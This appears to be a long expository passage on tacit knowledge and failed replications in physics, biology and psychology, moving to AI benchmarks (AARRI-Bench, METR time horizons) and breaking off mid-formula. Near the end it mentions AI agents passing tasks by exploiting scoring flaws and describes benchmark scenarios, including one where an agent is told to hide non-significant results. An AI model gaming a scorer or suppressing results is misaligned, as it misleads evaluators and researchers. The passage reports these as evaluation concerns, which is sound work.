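When Collins pressed him, Donald gave a more specific reason for trusting Checkhov. Checkhov would suggest a small change to the apparatus and the reading would improve, or he would warn that a change would make it worse and be right. Some of the trust therefore rested on ordinary evidence, since they saw his predictions come true, even though none of the readings was yet high.

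After the episode of the wrong crystal, the group accepted that Checkhov had made a mistake about one piece of sapphire and went on believing him about the rest. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence of events almost as disproof.

This mattered because trust affects how long a group will persist with a failing replication. Collins argues that replication can depend on trust, though scientists usually think of replication as a reason to trust a result. Western laboratories trusted the Moscow group enough to keep trying for years, and the visits gave the Glasgow group enough confidence to redouble its efforts.

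Donald was speaking after the group had succeeded, when it was easy to remember Checkhov as obviously reliable. A group that had put the same trust in a mistaken colleague would also have kept going, and would have wasted more time. The study explains why these physicists persevered, but a single success cannot show how often such trust is justified.

It also shows how a test can miss progress. Scoring the Glasgow group on its highest Q at the end of 1998 would have shown no breakthrough from either visit. But by then the group had the confidence to continue and had begun to learn how Checkhov worked. The benefit did not appear in the score until the following summer.

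### The experimenters' regress

Scientists can get stuck in a circle when they try to settle a dispute by repeating an experiment. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Normally, an experimenter demonstrates competence by getting a result in the right range, but this is impossible if the dispute is about what the right range is. If one laboratory detects gravitational waves and another does not, physicists can't decide which did the experiment properly unless they know whether there were any waves to detect, which is what the experiments were meant to find out.

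The sapphire physicists largely avoided this problem because errors nearly always lower Q. A loose clamp, a dry thread or a poor vacuum drains energy from the crystal. For the crystal to ring longer by accident, something would have to feed it energy at its own frequency, about 40,000 vibrations a second, as it rang down. Faults in the laser system might also produce a falsely high figure, though Collins thinks this unlikely. Cheating would be easy, since anyone could put a false time-scale on the record. Fraud aside, a reading of 10⁸ is good evidence that the crystal's Q is at least that high and that the experimenter knew how to hang it.

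A low reading is much more ambiguous. The group spent three weeks on Checkhov's first crystal without being able to tell whether their technique or the sapphire was at fault, and they found out only from the Moscow notebooks. So a low Q indicates a lack of skill only if somebody already knows that the crystal is good. Even then, it doesn't show what went wrong, because a bad clamp and a badly greased thread can give the same number.

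Checkhov's patience was good practice because errors in this measurement mostly lower the reading, so an experimenter can reasonably keep trying and report the highest value. In an experiment where errors can push the answer up or down, the same habit would favor results that errors had pushed up. A newcomer who learned persistence from Checkhov could therefore do harm by applying it in another field.

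### Reporting how hard it was

Checkhov's patience came partly from knowing how difficult the measurement was. Collins gives the example of a learner who believes that anyone can master a bicycle in one minute, and who would conclude after a few minutes of falling off that nobody can ride one. Scientific papers encourage the same mistake because, by convention, they leave out how many attempts the work took.

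Collins proposed that scientists publish what he called a second-order measure of skill, which records how hard a result was to get at first and how hard it remains. In his model report, the experimenters needed 17 months and about 165 runs of around a day each for their first success. They now need about 7 two-hour runs for most new samples, with a range of roughly 1 to 13, and they include a chart for the last ten samples. The work falls from about 165 days to about 14 hours. Collins offers these figures as an example of the format and does not say that they come from a real laboratory's records.

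The idea came from a study of veterinary surgery. In *Inside knowledge*, Pinch, Collins and Carbone (1996) accepted that people learn skills within a community, but wanted to know which aspects of a skill people could still put into words. From watching surgeons, they identified "hardness", a roughly quantitative measure that helped to explain how people deal with uncertainty about a task and learn new skills. For example, a surgeon who cannot explain how to make a difficult cut may still be able to tell a student that it is difficult. Their later chapter, *Cutting Up Skills* (1997), discusses estimating difficulty as an element of surgical and other abilities.

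Such a report would help a learner decide when to worry. The Glasgow group's 20 suspensions are only about an eighth of the 165 runs in the model report, so if the group had known that figure, three weeks of failure would have seemed unremarkable. A published number can partly replace trust, although the reader still has to trust whoever published it. The later figures are useful too, because they show whether a skill stays difficult after the first success. Collins says measuring Q is more like golf than cycling in this respect.

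However, a learner who knows that the first success took 165 runs still does not know what to change on the next one. The count also mixes lack of skill with bad luck. The weeks spent on the wrong crystal would have added to the total, though no amount of skill could have made that crystal ring longer. The pioneers' total may also be a poor guide for someone who has an expert in the room. Scientists might be reluctant to publish the figures, which Collins concedes would look like an admission of weakness under present conventions.

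By 2008 much of the method had been written down. Murray explains that experimenters should hang the sample in a single loop of silk, grease the thread and repeat the measurement with many loop lengths. But the measurement was still difficult. Two sapphire samples with the same standard polish gave losses that differed by a factor of two at one frequency. When Murray calculated how much friction a mirror coating added to sapphire, he got a negative value for two of the vibrations, which is impossible. He suspected that the suspension had also been draining energy from the uncoated crystals, so that their true losses were lower than he had measured.

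## Biology laboratories that followed one protocol and got different results

Biologists work with tissue, cells and animals that vary from one batch to the next, so a disagreement between two laboratories has more possible causes than a low reading from a sapphire crystal. Some groups have tried to rule out as many of these causes as they could by agreeing on one protocol, sharing supplies and comparing results. Because they did the same work in parallel, they could see how much their results differed under a shared protocol and how long it took to bring them into agreement.

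### Stirring and rocking

*Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines, Su and colleagues, 2014) describes a collaboration between Mina Bissell's group in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's group in Boston on the different kinds of cell in the human breast. Both groups broke breast tissue into single cells and put them through a cell sorter, which measures the light from fluorescent antibodies attached to each cell. Plotting the brightness of one dye against another gives a profile in which each type of cell should form its own cluster. The groups used seemingly identical methods, reagents and specimens, but their profiles did not match, even when they repeated the work.

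The two laboratories spent more than a year on the problem, according to a 2017 commentary in *Nature* by Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips, who run a project on ageing in worms. They found the cause only when they worked side by side. To free the cells, biologists soak the tissue in enzymes and keep it moving. One laboratory stirred it vigorously, while the other rocked it gently for longer.

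This is a case of mismatched salience, like the short thread in Moscow. Each group knew how it agitated its samples but had no reason to think the other did it differently. Once they knew, either could have written the missing instruction in a few words. Neither group clearly lacked skill, since both could carry out their own procedure. An examiner who used the Berkeley profile as the answer key would have failed competent people in Boston, and vice versa.

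The case has become a favourite example, partly because the laboratories found the cause. Two laboratories that argue for a year without finding it are much less likely to publish a paper, so we cannot tell from this case how often working side by side succeeds.

In a larger study, HMS LINCS, the Harvard Medical School centre in a programme that catalogues how cells respond to drugs, sent four other centres the same breast cells, drugs and growth media, along with a standard protocol. All five measured how sensitive the cells were to eight drugs over 72 hours, and their results differed by as much as 200-fold. The Harvard centre examined possible causes, including the method of reading the assay, the use of automation, the dose range and the cell line isolate, and improved the procedures.

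To check the improvements, it then trained technical staff who had never seen the protocol. This was two years after the start, and their results were indistinguishable from those of two years earlier. So the skill had passed to new people, which the two breast-tissue groups could not show by agreeing with each other. But because the new staff were trained, their success does not show whether the improved document would have been enough without a teacher.

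### Three laboratories and 22 strains of worm

The worm project also began with a failed replication. Lithgow's group had reported that certain compounds made the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* live longer. A group led by David Gems could not get the same result, whatever it tried, and published the failure in 2003. According to Fight Aging!'s *Coverage of the Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, this experience pushed Lithgow towards standardised testing. The US National Institute on Aging set up the programme in 2013, with laboratories in California, New Jersey and Oregon (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025, *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*).

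The three laboratories first found that they differed widely in how they prepared media, grew the bacteria that the worms eat and handled the animals. They wrote detailed operating procedures and bought the same reagents, and one laboratory froze and distributed all the worm stocks. All three kept the worms at 20°C and 80% humidity, and excluded any population that had starved, become contaminated or come out of the freezer within the last three generations. University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast* quotes the three leaders as saying that it still took more than a year of pilot experiments and "discussion of methods in excruciating detail" before the systematic differences almost disappeared.

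In *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017) then measured how much variation was left. They followed more than 21,000 worms from 22 strains of three species and calculated how much of the variation in lifespan came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Species, and strains within species | 20% |
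| Systematic differences between laboratories | effectively none |
| One laboratory differing on a particular species or strain | about 7% |
| Repeat trials within a laboratory | 9% |
| Plates within a trial | 6% |
| Differences between experimenters | none |
| Unexplained differences between individual worms | 57% |

The zero for experimenters is striking because counting dead worms is harder than it looks and takes training, according to *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects*. After the pilots, the results no longer depended on who did the counting or in which state, but they did depend on when the assay was run. Lucanic and colleagues found that repeating an assay a month later could change the result as much as switching to another species.

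The table also shows why a larger experiment would not have solved this. A trial used about 105 worms on three plates. Taking the shares as variances, the error in the average lifespan from one trial is roughly

9 + 6/3 + 57/105 ≈ 11.5

on a scale where the total variation is 100. Ten times as many worms on the same three plates would reduce this only to about 11.1, because all of them would share whatever was peculiar to that trial. Running three separate trials would reduce it to 3.8.

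Trials of one strain, HK104, split into two nearly distinct groups. The worms were short-lived in 13 of the laboratories' 25 survival assays and long-lived in the other 12. Lucanic and colleagues found no sign that the investigator, site, reagent batch, temperature or humidity was responsible. They suspect that the worms can enter either of two physiological states in response to some unknown cue. If the trials were independent, two equally skilled laboratories that each ran one trial would get opposite results about half the time (2 × 13/25 × 12/25 ≈ 0.50), and each might then reasonably but wrongly suspect the other's technique.

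The project brought the laboratories' results into agreement, but nobody knows which of their old habits had caused the differences, because the laboratories changed everything at once and never tested the variables one by one. Lucanic and colleagues do not claim that the shared procedures are the best ones.

The three laboratories also tested ten compounds that might extend life, and six did so in at least one strain. The other four (aspirin, curcumin, quercetin and valproic acid) did not extend life in the standard laboratory strain, although earlier papers had reported that they did. Clumsiness is an unlikely explanation, because the laboratories had just spent more than a year learning to get matching results. The procedure also differed for at least one compound. The earlier researchers had given worms valproic acid from conception, while the project gave it only to adults. Researchers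 could test whether that difference matters without any appeal to skill.

### Expert advice on failed psychology experiments

In both the breast-tissue and worm cases, people who disagreed eventually agreed, and scientists whose results fail to replicate can cite such cases in their defence. Bissell had already warned in 2013 that the push for replication could unfairly malign researchers whose techniques are better learned in person, and *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on tacit knowledge, took up her warning. If she is right about most failed replications, expert help should make many of them succeed.

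Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Many Labs 5*. An earlier project had tried to replicate about 100 psychology findings, and in 11 cases the original authors had objected to the design before any data were collected. Critics later blamed the project's poor results on such flaws. The *Many Labs 5* team reran ten of the 11 studies, each in two versions. One version used the earlier replication protocol. For the other, the team revised that protocol to meet the original authors' objections. Expert reviewers, often the original researchers, then critiqued it, and the team kept revising until the journal's editor accepted it. In half of the studies, the team could randomly assign participants to the two versions. Altogether, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites.

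Some of the revisions were details an outsider might miss. For a study of young children, the reviewers asked for comparison pictures of frogs instead of caterpillars. For other studies, they asked for students at elite universities instead of online workers, or for scenarios that participants would find more familiar.

The advice made almost no difference. Ebersole and colleagues measured effects as correlations, r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was .37 in the original studies, .04 with the old protocol and .05 with the revised one. Squaring r gives the share of variation explained, which was about 14% for the typical original effect and about a quarter of 1% with the revised protocol. In the main analysis, the revised protocols raised r by an average of .002, with a 95% confidence interval from −.04 to .04. Even an increase of .04 would close only about an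 eighth of the gap between the old protocol's median and the original one.

Two of the ten revised versions reached statistical significance, while none of the old versions did so in the original direction. The most promising result came from a study of people's willingness to make peace after a quarrel. The old version asked participants to imagine a colleague who had taken two weeks off for a honeymoon, and the new one a student whose roommate was making them move out. The effect rose from .02 in the old version to .09 in the new one, but it had been .27 in the original study. One such improvement among ten studies could easily be luck. In a study of racial attitudes, the revised version moved the effect in the wrong direction, to −.16.

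This tested only advice that experts could write down, so tacit skill could still have played a part. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they refer to expertise "that can be communicated through peer review". No reviewer stood beside the replicators, and if Hines and colleagues had relied on written reviews, a reviewer who did not know that stirring mattered would not have mentioned it. But much of the work here consisted of giving people scenarios to read and questions to answer, and it is hard to think what a visitor would learn by watching that. Most of these replications more likely failed because the original effects were much smaller than reported, or absent.

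The study is less informative about expertise in general. Advice cannot make a false finding replicate, and these ten findings may have been unusually weak. The replicators were also competent psychologists who had already made a serious attempt, so the study compared expert work with and without extra advice.

### What the original authors could supply

Cancer biology involves much more work done by hand. In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, a team set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 of the papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the team did not complete the rest.

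The team could not design any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. About half needed at least a moderate amount of clarification from the original authors. The papers typically left out details such as catalogue numbers, cell density, how much virus to add, and how many cells to inject into a mouse. Almost all of this is ordinary information that somebody once had in a notebook. It is tacit only in Collins's broad sense that nobody had set it out for the reader, so these figures are better evidence of thin reporting than of skills that are hard to describe.

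The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and for 32% they did not help at all or never replied. Heavier requests were only slightly less likely to get a good answer (the correlation was −0.20), so workload explains little of the difference. The most helpful authors tracked down former colleagues and volunteered extra details. In one case they supplied the stock numbers of the mice, the timing of the injections, the tumour cells, their raw data, and an extra assay left out of the paper because the journal limited supplementary figures. A moderately helpful author might answer every request but describe some detail only by saying that "a standard procedure was used." The least helpful authors ignored repeated messages, or questioned the value of replications and declined to help.

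This kind of help let the team write protocols, but the protocols often still did not work. Outside experts also reviewed them, and the team started 76 experiments. Of these, 51 needed changes after they began, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those.

Troubleshooting worked in one case but not in another. In the first, the team injected mice with tumour cells that were supposed to glow to show when to start treatment. The tumours grew but the glow never appeared, although the team had followed the original timing. It selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find a better schedule and completed the experiment. In the second, at least 80% of a population of brain-tumour cells had to carry a certain gene before the main experiment could begin. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped when the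 costs became too high.

The second case resembles that of the British group that copied a laser and could not make it work, except that here the researchers who had reported success were offering advice. Those researchers may have done something they did not know was important, or the procedure may never have worked as well as they had reported. Errington and colleagues rightly count the original claim as untested, since the experiment that would have tested it never took place.

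### When missing skill is a testable explanation

Whether a failure counts against a finding depends on how often competent people would fail even if the finding were true. Suppose that a finding is as likely to be true as false, that a false one always fails to replicate, and that a competent laboratory misses a true one with probability h because of some unwritten step. After one failure, the probability that the finding is true is

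h / (1 + h)

If h is 0.3, a single failure lowers the probability that the finding is true from 50% to 23%. If h is 0.9, the probability falls only to 47%. A scientist who blames every failure on the others' lack of skill is in effect claiming that h is close to 1. This protects the finding but implies that hardly anybody else can produce the effect.

People can check the claim if its defender names the missing step and predicts the effect of changing it. In the breast-tissue case, the prediction is that the laboratory that stirs the tissue will get the other laboratory's profile if it rocks the tissue instead, and vice versa. A defender who cannot name the step can still invite the sceptic to the bench and then see whether the sceptic gets the result at home, as the Glasgow physicist did at Stanford. If the effect appears only while the original scientist is in the room, something other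 than skill may be producing it.

An explanation for a failed replication deserves much less credit when it is first raised after the result. In the cancer project, one team tested a drug on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. In its plan, the team said it could not get all of the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers raised no concern. When the results did not match the original, reviewers argued that the different cell lines might be the reason. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it was identical to the original's. They asked the team to call its result inconclusive. The team refused because nobody had tested the possible explanations, but it discussed them in its paper.

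The reviewers could have been right about the cell lines, but they had no experiment comparing the two sets. Without one, anyone could have used the same objection to excuse almost any failure.

A reader commenting under the *Nature* editorial gave a more notorious example. In January 2014, researchers led from Japan reported in *Nature* that a brief bath in acid could turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, which they called STAP cells. Other laboratories could not reproduce this, and the journal retracted the papers that July. The reader noted that one of the main arguments from the claim's supporters was that others lacked the unwritten technique, and suggested that scientists who make this argument hold an open house where their peers can sit at the bench.

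Such a demonstration is easiest to judge when everyone agrees what success looks like. When they don't, they face the experimenters' regress, and Collins and Evans argue that scientists then decide together which result is right and who was competent to get it. The cell-sorting groups had no agreed right answer either, but they escaped the regress because they were collaborators with nothing to gain from proving each other wrong, and because they could look for the cause of the difference without first deciding whose profile was correct.

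### The time it took to find a missing step

Hines and colleagues needed more than a year to find one difference in one step. The worm laboratories also took more than a year to remove their differences, and never learned which ones had mattered. In the cancer project, a replication took an average of 197 weeks from choosing the paper to having the results accepted, including 90 weeks for the experiments.

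The laboratories did not spend all of this time looking for missing skills. One cancer team waited more than a year for the paperwork to release a piece of DNA, then gave up and made its own. Other delays were unavoidable because the evidence took time to collect. *C. elegans* lives for about three weeks, so each survival trial takes at least that long. One trial of HK104 does not reveal that the strain has two typical lifespans, which the laboratories saw only after combining many trials.

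A test lasting a few hours could now include the stirring problem. An examiner might show a candidate the two breast-tissue profiles, describe both procedures and ask what caused the difference. A good answer would show that the candidate could identify the relevant step once both procedures had been written down. The researchers in Berkeley and Boston did not have those descriptions to compare until they had worked at the same bench.

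## A question-and-answer test for belonging to a research field

Scientists could physically examine the laser, the crystal and the breast tissue, but they can't do the same with a sense of which papers to ignore or where a colleague's argument is weak. Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans test for this kind of knowledge through conversation. In their Imitation Game, a judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, a member and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. A pretender who has absorbed the group's tacit understanding should be hard to spot, even if nobody can say what that understanding is.

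### How the game works

The mathematician Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, gave written answers and each tried to pass for the other. Collins and Evans returned to testing people, often running two games together. In one, sighted judges question a sighted person and a blind person who is pretending to see. In the other, blind judges question a blind person and a sighted person who is pretending to be blind. Collins (2016) reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that the blind pretenders do much better because they have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people have spent long among the blind. The second game is a useful check because good results in the first might only mean that the pretence is easy.

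A judge can name the pretender or admit to being unable to tell. A simple way to score a game is

(right identifications − wrong identifications) / number of judges

which gives 1 if every judge catches the pretender and about 0 if they are all guessing. Most of the results are averages that compare groups, as Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, point out, and averages do not certify any one person. The best-known result is an exception.

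### Collins among the physicists

Collins, who has no physics degree, attended nearly every gravitational-wave physics conference and workshop for about a decade from the mid-1990s. In a trial that *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two mistook him for the physicist. The score is (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22, so he passed.

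The rules helped him by excluding mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his PhD. Obvious signs of style were edited out, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance. The nine judges also read a finished exchange and could not ask their own questions, so the trial was like a benchmark with seven fixed items, except that it had no answer key.

We can't tell from those nine verdicts whether someone who knew less would have failed. Collins tested this in 2015, when he suspected that his expertise was fading. A physics professor set eight new questions, such as whether physicists could separate two signals that arrived one second apart. Nine people answered, and several groups marked each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), giving totals between 8 and 32.

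| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

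The specialists scored Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. A gap of two points means little with only three physicists to compare him with. The third column matters more for test design. Social scientists with no background in the field read the same answers and gave everybody about the same mark. The answers showed a skill that affected the score only when the marker had some of it too.

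The test also helped Collins find a gap in his own knowledge. One question was what noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Collins thought the main reason for building underground was to escape changes in the air's gravitational pull as wind altered its density, and he marked the physicists down for saying otherwise. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer had been right ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that effect to be small, and now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. He had missed the change because he had been going to only about one meeting a year.

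### Talking physics and doing physics

Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's talk and judgements without the ability to do its practical work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do that work and add to it. Collins and Evans think people can acquire interactional expertise through conversation alone. An early inspiration for this idea was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but was, according to Sacks, completely fluent, and could talk about activities she had never been able to try.

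Collins and Evans's boldest claim is that no test using only language can distinguish a person with enough interactional expertise from someone who does the work. They did not really believe this. They ran the games with blind people partly to find where the claim failed, and were surprised when they didn't find out. If the claim is right, no set of questions about gravitational-wave physics can reliably separate a physicist from a very well-informed talker, so passing such a test cannot be evidence of contributory expertise.

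By his own account, Collins could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus. The test banned mathematics, so he never had to calculate. The difference between discussing the work and doing it also mattered in the laser study, where learning from someone who had never built a laser was not enough.

Interactional expertise is still worth having, and peer reviewers and managers of technical projects depend on it. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with instruments 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that the extra length would make up the remaining difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument that the large detectors would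 need. It had not, so Collins asked whether some noise could depend on power recycling. Barish agreed that it could, but called such noise technical and boring, and insisted that it was not fundamental. In his notes on the transcript, Collins challenges readers to work out his reply to Barish before they read on. This is a good test because people can feel that they understand a subject after a clear explanation, yet be unable to take the argument a step further.

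### Collins's case against machines

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that a machine would have to take part in human society to use language as humans do, and that processing data about society was not enough. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), a review of the book, repeats an example in which Collins ran the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" through Google Translate and back. The phrase survived translation into Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". Collins wanted a harder Turing test, with highly skilled judges who could ask a wide range of questions over an extended period.

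Large language models made that kind of example less persuasive, and Collins changed his objection. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that the newer systems embed themselves in human language much more as humans do. He says they still lack primary socialisation, in which small children learn a language and a moral code from their families. Models instead learn from the internet, and people try to correct their behaviour afterwards. He allows that later systems might acquire an equivalent to primary socialisation.

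Collins and Thorne apply this to science in their argument about closed groups of experts. Knowledge at the frontier begins as talk, and a model can learn it only after somebody has written it down. They tested the idea with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one of which contains a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

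In April 2025 Collins and Thorne put this to 20 models, and all of them recommended swapping. They also asked people, and all ten of the replies they counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. They discarded four other replies, two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. Even if those four count as failures, 10 of 14 people passed and none of the models did.

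The difference is large, but it concerns everyday common sense and models that are now old. Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the puzzle once people had discussed it in print, and said this would reflect a change in the human text rather than better reasoning. They can explain any later success on the same puzzle this way, which makes their theory hard to test. One of their own examples also counts against it. ChatGPT failed a version with glass doors in 2023 but later solved it. Collins then made the doors opaque again and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and the paper admits that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

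Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, came closer to testing membership of a research field. They asked a group of models to write a paper announcing that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models identified the neutron star's mass as impossible, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None identified the second error, which was that such a heavy system's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect.

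A gravitational-wave physicist would probably have spotted both problems, but neither depends on anything unwritten. The limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, and so is a rough formula for the frequency at which two non-spinning bodies finish their inspiral:

f ≈ 4,400 Hz / (total mass in suns)

For this pair it gives about 4 hertz, while LIGO's detectors are of little use below about 10 hertz. The models probably had these facts but did not use them to challenge what they were told. This is a serious fault in a collaborator, but it is weak evidence that the models lacked *tacit* knowledge. Collins and his co-authors also did not give the prompt to any physicists for comparison.

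### Three replies

Collins's own success supports the first reply, which is that text carries much of what a community knows. He learned to pass as a physicist mainly by talking, and he writes that in some senses "language contains practice". If a person can come to understand a practice through language alone, a machine might too. Collins would answer that experts' conversations are not in the machine's training data. But he and Thorne treat emails between people who have met as a continuation of conversation, so the problem is partly a lack of access. A research group could give a model its messages, notebooks and recordings of its meetings. Collins and Thorne agree that something like this is becoming possible. They say the model would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, as Collins did, but he passed without one.

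The second reply is that models learn rules nobody has stated. The rules of a language are one of Collins's standard examples of collective tacit knowledge. No grammarian has written them all down, yet language models produce fluent, grammatical sentences. Collins accepts that neural networks can learn new rules without a person programming them. His own test accepts any imitation that insiders cannot tell from the real thing, so he needs a reason other than "it imitates without understanding" to reject a machine that passes.

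The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that shared tacit knowledge exists. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asks how the same tacit knowledge could pass from one person to another when people can observe only each other's behaviour. He thinks that each person forms habits from their own experience and from other people's corrections. Two physicists may reject the same paper because of different habits. On this view, there is no shared tacit knowledge for a machine to lack, and the only question is how closely its performance matches the physicists'.

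The Imitation Game cannot settle this dispute, because it tests only performance. Collins's outdated answer about underground detectors fits both accounts. Collins might say he had lost touch with what the community knew, and Turner might say Collins had missed ten years of corrections. They could still agree that people who stop mixing with a field fall behind. How much contact a machine would need is still an open question. Baum recalls asking experts in artificial general intelligence, about a decade before his review, whether such a system would need a body. Most thought text or voice would probably be enough, and he suspects they were right.

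### Research judgement as a set of scenarios

AARRI-Bench ("Act As a Real Research Intern") is meant to measure some of the same judgement without a human judge. To build it, Wang, Lv and colleagues (*Act As a Real Researcher*, 2026) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students, to write tasks based on their own difficulties with AI agents. They wanted tasks that people find easy and agents often get wrong. The 82 tasks, all set in AI research, fall into four categories: awareness of the field's context, independence of mind, interaction with people and tools, and hands-on work.

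Each task gives the agent written instructions and a sealed environment containing papers, data or logs. A script then checks the agent's work, and the agent passes only if the work meets every condition. Of the 16 combinations of model and agent software, the best was Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple program called Mini-SWE-Agent, which passed 56 tasks (68.3%). Its pass rate was 76.9% on independence of mind, 64.7% on context, and lowest on hands-on work, at 57.1%.

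With one attempt at each task, the standard error on the overall score is about

√(0.683 × 0.317 / 82) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. The runner-up, the same model in different software, passed only three fewer tasks, so the order of these two could easily be luck. The results include no human scores either. The claim that people find the tasks easy therefore rests on the opinion of those who wrote them, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

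In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript and scores it on several qualities, including reproducibility. The accompanying data are fabricated, and every result ends in the same digit. If final digits were random, the chance of ten results all sharing one would be one in a billion (0.1⁹). The instructions require a low score for any serious problem but do not mention the digits. Only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, caught the pattern. The other agents criticised smaller flaws. The same model missed the pattern in another program, so its one success is not good evidence of a dependable skill.

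This task relies on knowledge that people have already written down, since repeated final digits are a familiar warning sign of invented data. The hard part is thinking to look for them. That is a real research skill, and the task tests it because an agent that does not look will fail. However, whoever wrote the script had to know in advance what the agent should find. The same is true of all 82 tasks, so the benchmark can test whether an agent applies known lessons without a reminder, but not whether it has judgement that researchers cannot yet explain.

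Some tasks also include the reminder. In one, a senior researcher tells the agent to report the only significant result out of 12, with p = 0.031, and to hide the rest. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one p-value that low would turn up about 31% of the time (1 − 0.969¹²). The instructions already state the stricter threshold for 12 comparisons, 0.0042, and describe hiding the other results as selective reporting, so an agent could pass largely by repeating these points.

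Another task shows how a fixed answer can simplify a judgement. The agent reads the logs of five unsuccessful attempts to improve a language model and must recommend whether to continue or try something else. The correct answer is to stop, which is sensible here because the results have levelled off. But the Glasgow physicists were right to keep going after 20 failed suspensions, and they did so largely because they trusted their Russian colleague. Almost all of these scenarios take less than ten minutes, which is too short to give an agent much reason to trust anyone.

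### Insiders and answer keys

A live judge can ask a follow-up question, as Collins did with Barish, and can invent one that is not in any model's training data. More importantly, an insider can recognise a good answer without having written it down beforehand. Wang, Lv and colleagues avoided AI judges to keep their scoring reproducible, but acknowledge that their scripts' heavy use of pattern matching makes the evaluation less robust. A script might reject a sound judgement because of its wording.

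Live questioning takes up experts' time, samples are usually small, and markers disagree. Collins also gave his 2015 answers to two physicists from outside the field. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other marked almost at random. Outsiders are also easy to mislead. When Collins and his physicist colleagues set up a version of ChatGPT to treat ten fringe papers as authoritative, specialists gave its answers marks close to zero, but the non-physicists on the team could not have seen the fault without the specialists' help.

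A better test for a machine would be the 2006 trial with a model in Collins's place. A physicist would write new questions, the model and a colleague would answer them, and other physicists would judge the answers without knowing whose they were. Passing would be good evidence of interactional expertise, but the test would not measure whether the model can tell how seriously to take what somebody says, which matters a great deal over a year. When LIGO made its first detection in September 2015, Collins went through 104 emails from the first two days and found that he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 senders. He thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could repair his technical knowledge with a few phone calls, but he often could not tell how seriously to take a sender's claims, and learning that takes years. Physicists still gave him 25 out of 32 in the test that same year.

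## The METR time horizon and its extension to a year of work

Unlike the short scenarios in AARRI-Bench, METR's tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and its time horizon puts them on one scale. People can therefore use it to estimate when AI agents might manage a year of research, or about 2,000 working hours. The estimate assumes that the trend will continue far beyond METR's longest tasks, and that a year of joint research is like one very long task.

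### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, and METR enlarged the suite to 228 in January 2026. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest include factual questions about programming languages. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, describes one of the longest, which is to fix the control algorithm of a robot whose wheels slip. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

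METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. Some tasks have no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for these tasks, which make up 29% of the suite according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

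An AI agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

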